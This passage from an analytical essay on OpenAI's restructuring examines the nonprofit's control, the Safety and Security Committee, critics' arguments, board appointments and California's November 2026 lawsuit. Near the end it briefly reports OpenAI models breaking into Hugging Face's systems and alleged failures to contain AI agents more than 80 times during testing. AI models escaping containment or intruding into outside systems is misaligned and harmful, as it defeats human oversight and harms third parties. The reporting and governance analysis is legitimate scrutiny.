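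The nonprofit also keeps its Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can require safety measures or halt a model's release, even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair must sit on the nonprofit's board but not the PBC's, and may attend all PBC board meetings. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told CalMatters that the committee was meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal, though he wanted to see who would serve on it, according to LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*.

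These terms are a large improvement on the December 2024 plan, which gave the nonprofit no safety role, but they compare less favorably with the old structure. The SSC already had the power to halt releases, as the MOU acknowledges, and the old operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, not only those about safety. Not For Private Gain regretted that the new duty does not explicitly cover areas such as lobbying. One of Weissman's main complaints in his September 2025 letter was that OpenAI had lobbied the federal government to override state AI laws.

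The nonprofit gained free access to the PBC's research, models and staff for its charitable work. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, its board decides. OpenAI also agreed that the PBC would follow the OpenAI Charter, which includes a promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that gets close to AGI first. The promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, so it may not legally bind the company.

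California separately secured a commitment that both headquarters would stay in the state. That commitment benefits California's economy more than humanity as a whole, though it also helps keep OpenAI within reach of the state's charity regulator. Even this commitment is subject to the directors' duties and the nonprofit's ability to advance its mission.

### Where the protections are weak

Paragraph 2 of the MOU lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up its Class N stock. The nonprofit's guaranteed control and most of its approval rights last only as long as it holds those shares. The MOU sets no price for giving them up, although by Public Citizen's usual formula, control of a $500 billion company would be worth $100 billion or more. The board's legal duties would still apply, so Bonta could challenge a giveaway as a misuse of charitable assets.

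He might have little time to do so. Under paragraph 19, the nonprofit must give him at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a cut in the rights of the Class N shares. The notice period starts only once he has all the material facts. He can't veto these changes, and would presumably have to go to court if he objected.

The overlap between the boards is a more immediate problem. When the deal closed, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The MOU required only one more such director within a year. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that the nonprofit's directors, who appoint and remove the PBC's directors, are mostly appointing and removing themselves. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on their separate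 duties, but the PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it.

The exact scope of the SSC's authority is also hard to establish, because the MOU defines it partly by a September 2024 board resolution, which OpenAI had not published, and partly by "current practice".

### How people reacted

The attorneys general defended the deal mostly by comparing it with OpenAI's first plan. Jennings said that she and Bonta had pushed OpenAI to abandon that plan. Bonta said his office had won concessions that "ensure charitable assets are used for their intended purpose". OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), partly supported this account in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing that the board had made several changes after talking to the two offices.

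Not For Private Gain, whose organizers had argued that no payment could replace nonprofit control, called the outcome "a substantial improvement" on the first plan but said it was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The improvements it cited were the duty to put the mission first on safety matters, the powers of the Safety and Security Committee, and the states' continuing oversight. It also worried that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to favor speed, because the payout depends on enormous growth within 15 years.

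That comparison with the first plan is a fair measure of what the states achieved in negotiation, but it overstates how well they protected the charity, because the nonprofit already had control and a claim on profits above the cap. Mowshowitz made this point with the analogy of a mugger who demands all your money and settles for half.

EyesOnOpenAI had wanted the assets to go to an independent charity, as Public Citizen had, and was much less satisfied. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of its members, said that the shared directors created "a bazillion conflicts of interest" and that other startups might copy the structure to avoid taxes. Economic Security Project announced in 2026 that the coalition was urging Bonta to revisit the agreement. By then it could point to evidence from Musk's lawsuit and to OpenAI's plans to go public. Bonta's office told the coalition that it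 was still investigating OpenAI, and in November 2026 the state sued the company over its safety claims, as reported in Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

Weissman rejected the deal on the day OpenAI announced it. In Public Citizen's *New OpenAI Restructuring Subordinating Nonprofit to For-profit is ‘Impermissible’*, he called it an attempt to "entrench the status quo" and again asked both states to dissolve the nonprofit. He wanted them to give new charities the nonprofit's $130 billion stake, plus the value of its control of OpenAI.

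Weissman expected the nonprofit to act as a corporate foundation. He pointed to its plan to spend part of an initial $25 billion on "technical solutions to AI resilience", or ways to reduce AI's risks, which he thought sounded like a project designed to help the company. The choice of cause is weak evidence for this, because he had himself proposed in January 2024 that the money endow foundations for AI safety. His argument about who chooses the grants is stronger. Not For Private Gain gave the example that the nonprofit might avoid funding research that could expose costly risks in OpenAI's own models.

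Weissman also predicted that the nonprofit would always vote its shares with management and so shield management from other investors. The voting rules support his prediction, because as long as the nonprofit backs the existing directors, the other shareholders must vote almost unanimously to remove even one of them.

In November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXSI to stop them from developing advanced AI systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026).

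## Does the nonprofit control the company?

On paper, the nonprofit controls the company, and testimony from 2026 shows that one of its committees has twice formally asked for AI models to be delayed. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, and there is little public evidence that they have overruled the business on anything except safety. Weissman's remedies depended on the stronger claim that the business ran the nonprofit.

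That claim could mean the nonprofit's directors wanted to restrain the company and couldn't, or that they could have but shared its commercial aims. Weissman raised both possibilities in his first letter. He didn't need to choose, because either would mean the charity had abandoned its purpose. But the remedy depends on which is true, since better directors would help if the old ones had the wrong aims, but not if investors and staff could overpower any board.

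### Altman's dismissal and return

The strongest and earliest evidence in the letters that the nonprofit does not control the company is the reversal of Altman's dismissal in November 2023. Weissman blamed the reversal on pressure from people with money at stake. Investors pushed for Altman's return, and Microsoft offered to hire him and all of OpenAI's employees. His departure had put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk, and employees threatened to resign en masse. Most of the directors who had voted to remove him then left the board, though Adam D'Angelo stayed.

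These events show that the board's legal power gave it little control once the staff could leave together for another employer. They don't show that the directors gave in for profit, since a board that cared only about the mission might also have taken Altman back. Control of a company with no staff would have given it little influence over AI. Weissman accepted that employees valued Altman's leadership and that the exact reason for the dismissal was unclear.

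Microsoft also gained a non-voting observer seat, which Weissman read as a sign of further influence. He did not know whether the seat was on the nonprofit's board or the company's. Either way, it adds little to his case, because Microsoft had just shown that it could put pressure on the board without a seat.

By December 2024, Weissman was describing the board from before November 2023 as what "a true nonprofit board" would look like. But he also cited Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, who said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about safety processes. If she was right, the nonprofit was already failing to supervise the company a year before the supposed takeover. Her account is one side of a bitter dispute, and Weissman relied on it only by assuming her claims were valid.

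### Altman's other businesses

In February 2024 the news site Axios reported that Altman was the sole owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which had declared $175 million to invest. OpenAI managed the fund but had no money in it, and Microsoft was among the investors. OpenAI called Altman's ownership temporary, although it had lasted more than a year. He gave it up in March.

Weissman did not claim that Altman had profited. The fund may have needed a legal owner while OpenAI set it up. Toner's later statement that Altman had not told the board he owned the fund is more damaging, because directors can't supervise a fund if they don't know who owns it.

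Merge Labs, a planned startup working on brain-computer interfaces, raised a similar problem in 2025. Altman would reportedly co-found it in a personal capacity, and OpenAI's venture arm would help fund it. He would then have a personal interest in the startup while running OpenAI and sitting on the board of its parent charity. Public Citizen called the details "murky" because the deal was not yet complete.

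This would be a serious conflict of interest, but directors with no stake in the deal could manage it by making the decision themselves. Weissman had no information on whether they would. OpenAI had taken some precautions in earlier cases. Altman reportedly recused himself from talks about buying electricity from Helion, a fusion company he chaired. OpenAI also said that its independent directors had approved a partnership with Reddit, in which Altman held a large stake.

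### Safety and lobbying

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's long-term safety team, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after promising it 20% of the company's computing power. Leike wrote that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Because he was describing his own work, his account is the best evidence in the letters about the company's priorities. But it gives only one side of an argument over resources, and it does not show whether the nonprofit's directors chose those priorities, tolerated them or knew nothing about them.

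The evidence from Voice Mode, a version of ChatGPT that speaks in a humanlike voice with apparent emotion, is weaker. Weissman feared that people would become emotionally dependent on it, and pointed out that Google had decided against humanlike voices for its assistant. A charity's subsidiary would be expected to be at least as cautious as an ordinary company. But OpenAI's mission is also to spread the benefits of AI, and its directors could honestly have thought the product worth the risk. Weissman conceded that the decision to release Voice Mode proved nothing by itself.

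Weissman's September 2025 letter also cited OpenAI's lobbying. Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that regulation of AI was "essential". In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws, and in return offered the government access to information from AI companies. This change in position clearly suited OpenAI's business, but people with no stake in its profits can also prefer one national standard to fifty state ones. Weissman accepted that OpenAI was free to advocate any view it liked.

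In all these cases Weissman inferred the nonprofit board's failures from the company's actions. Every decision he listed favored growth, which is some evidence for his inference. But board meetings are private, so the pattern does not rule out that the board objected or intervened without outsiders knowing.

### Has the nonprofit used its power since?

When the recapitalization closed in October 2025, Weissman predicted that the nonprofit would leave its power over the company "dormant". In May 2026, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, testified at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The committee had also held up other models by asking for more information before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

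Not For Private Gain (2026) quoted this testimony in a September review of OpenAI's compliance with the settlement. The group had opposed the restructuring, which is a reason to be cautious about its criticisms, but it had no motive to exaggerate evidence in OpenAI's favor.

Kolter does not say in the quoted testimony when the delays took place, but his testimony contradicts Weissman either way. If they came after October 2025, Weissman's prediction was wrong, and if they came earlier, the nonprofit was already exerting some control when Weissman saw only evidence of the opposite.

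Weissman had dismissed this same committee in June 2024 as little more than a "PR effort". That was reasonable at the time, because when OpenAI (2024) announced the committee, Altman was a member and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. It only later gained a chair from outside the company's board and the power to halt releases.

However, two delays don't amount to control of the company. Managers may not have pushed back because they respect the committee, or because its requests were easy to accept. A decision that the committee imposed against management's firm wishes would be stronger evidence of control, but there is no public example of one.

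In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The nonprofit's authority is greatest on safety, yet Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee had known about earlier failures to contain the models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

The company's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, was also out of date. By September it was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had promised in August to update it and had paused some work on its next model, Astra, until security improved. The pause shows some restraint, but there is no public evidence that the nonprofit's board was involved.

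Not For Private Gain also assessed 20 commitments in the settlement one by one:

| Status in September 2026 | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit holds the Class N stock; the SSC can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Notice to the attorneys general of major changes; training for shared directors |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
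| Uncertain | 1 | Board committees made up of independent directors |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Considering only the mission on safety; resources for the nonprofit; a majority of independent directors on the company's board |
| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; the first annual mission report |

The reviewers found no definite breach. "Presumed compliant" mostly means that outsiders had seen no sign of a violation and had no way to check. The company had not published its first mission report, which was due around the end of October.

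### Who sits on the board?

Under the MOU, OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who, like Kolter, served only the nonprofit. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the bank BNY to both boards. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointments to a possible stock market listing in 2027.

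Both banks are also OpenAI customers. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the nonprofit's ten directors, including Altman and Taylor, had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Taylor's company builds chatbots on OpenAI's models. These ties support Weissman's complaint that OpenAI picked the nonprofit's directors for their business experience.

The next appointee, Paul Christiano, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He later founded a nonprofit alignment research group and advised the US government. The OpenAI Foundation said he would be only a non-voting observer on the company's board, so his appointment appears to meet the MOU's requirement several weeks early.

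Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of people losing control of AI in the very near term. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His willingness to say this publicly makes it hard to see him as a commercial appointment.

Weissman doubts that any future board could restore the nonprofit's purpose, and Christiano's appointment will test that view. He has one of eleven votes on the nonprofit's board, and nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board. He may therefore have more influence on the SSC, which has its own powers.

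### Is it a corporate foundation?

Weissman also predicted that the nonprofit would act as a corporate foundation. Testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial from Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave this some support. When asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he said that it was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization", and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

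The question was about research, so his answer doesn't prove he had forgotten the nonprofit's duty to oversee the company. But the hiring fits his description. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. One was OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, hired to lead its work on reducing AI's risks to society. Not For Private Gain found several hires for grants and general operations, but no known staff for overseeing the company. The nonprofit also had no chief executive. The SSC therefore seems to depend on part-time directors and whatever help the company gives them.

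The nonprofit's grants have been small compared with its wealth. It gave $7.5 million in 2024, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), and about $41 million in 2025, according to the tax filing that Slashdot described. It planned to increase this to $1 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026).

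Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, so $1 billion is about 0.5% of it. Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that the nonprofit still qualifies as a public charity, so it does not have to pay out 5% a year, or roughly $10 billion, as a private foundation would.

The nonprofit had ordinary reasons to spend little at first. It began 2025 with about $14 million, and nearly all its wealth is in shares of a company that is not yet listed. So the low spending is weak evidence that the nonprofit serves the company, and what it funds is more informative.

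In June 2026 OpenAI's nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a group that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, a rival AI developer, appeared to be contributing from their businesses. If OpenAI's business would otherwise have paid, the nonprofit saved it an expense, much as Weissman had expected.

Against this, the nonprofit gave $450,000 to PICO California, a community organizing network that belongs to EyesOnOpenAI, the coalition that fought the restructuring. PICO's director told the Chronicle that the grant came with no limits on advocacy beyond the usual rules for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. A corporate foundation might well have avoided funding a critic. (OpenAI had also subpoenaed other members of the coalition in the Musk case, seeking evidence of ties to him.)

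### What would a stock market listing change?

Inside Philanthropy (2026) reported that OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Selling new shares to the public would reduce the nonprofit's percentage of the company without affecting its right to appoint the board, which comes from its Class N stock. Aguilar and Bracy pointed out that the nonprofit could sell its whole ordinary stake and still control the board.

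That is true of appointments, but with a smaller stake the nonprofit would have less protection against shareholders dismissing a director, which takes a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain estimated that the nonprofit's stake may already have fallen from 26% to 22.3% after a funding round in March 2026. If votes follow ownership, removing a director against the nonprofit's wishes would now take about 86% of the other shares, down from 90%. If the nonprofit sold all its shares, 67% would be enough, though it could still choose the replacement.

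Selling would have advantages too. EyesOnOpenAI wants the nonprofit to diversify in case AI companies lose value, and directors might find it easier to slow OpenAI down if less money depended on its growth. But public investors would bear more of the financial risk with little say over who runs the company, which was one of Weissman's objections in September 2025.

Reducing the Class N rights would still require the nonprofit's consent. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the SSC's powers, would remain in place after a stock market listing.

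### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names both the OpenAI Foundation and the company as defendants. It alleges that they misled and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, admitted to losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and obstructed Attorney General Bonta's investigation.

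Before the suit, OpenAI had called the Hugging Face break-in a potential "warning shot" and promised new safeguards.

Attorney General Bonta's office brought the case under California's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, the only statutes cited on the complaint's first page. The introduction uses "OpenAI" for both the nonprofit and the company and describes no separate act by the nonprofit. So naming the nonprofit as a defendant is not a finding that it neglected its charitable purpose or that the company controls it.

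The complaint accuses OpenAI of an internal culture that puts growth ahead of safety, which is close to what Weissman had been telling Bonta since 2024. If the state argued that the nonprofit was liable because it could have stopped the testing and did not, that would fit Weissman's claim that the business runs the charity less well than his prediction that the nonprofit would have power but not use it.

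The complaint also quotes a sentence warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The same sentence appears in Christiano's statement on joining the nonprofit's board.
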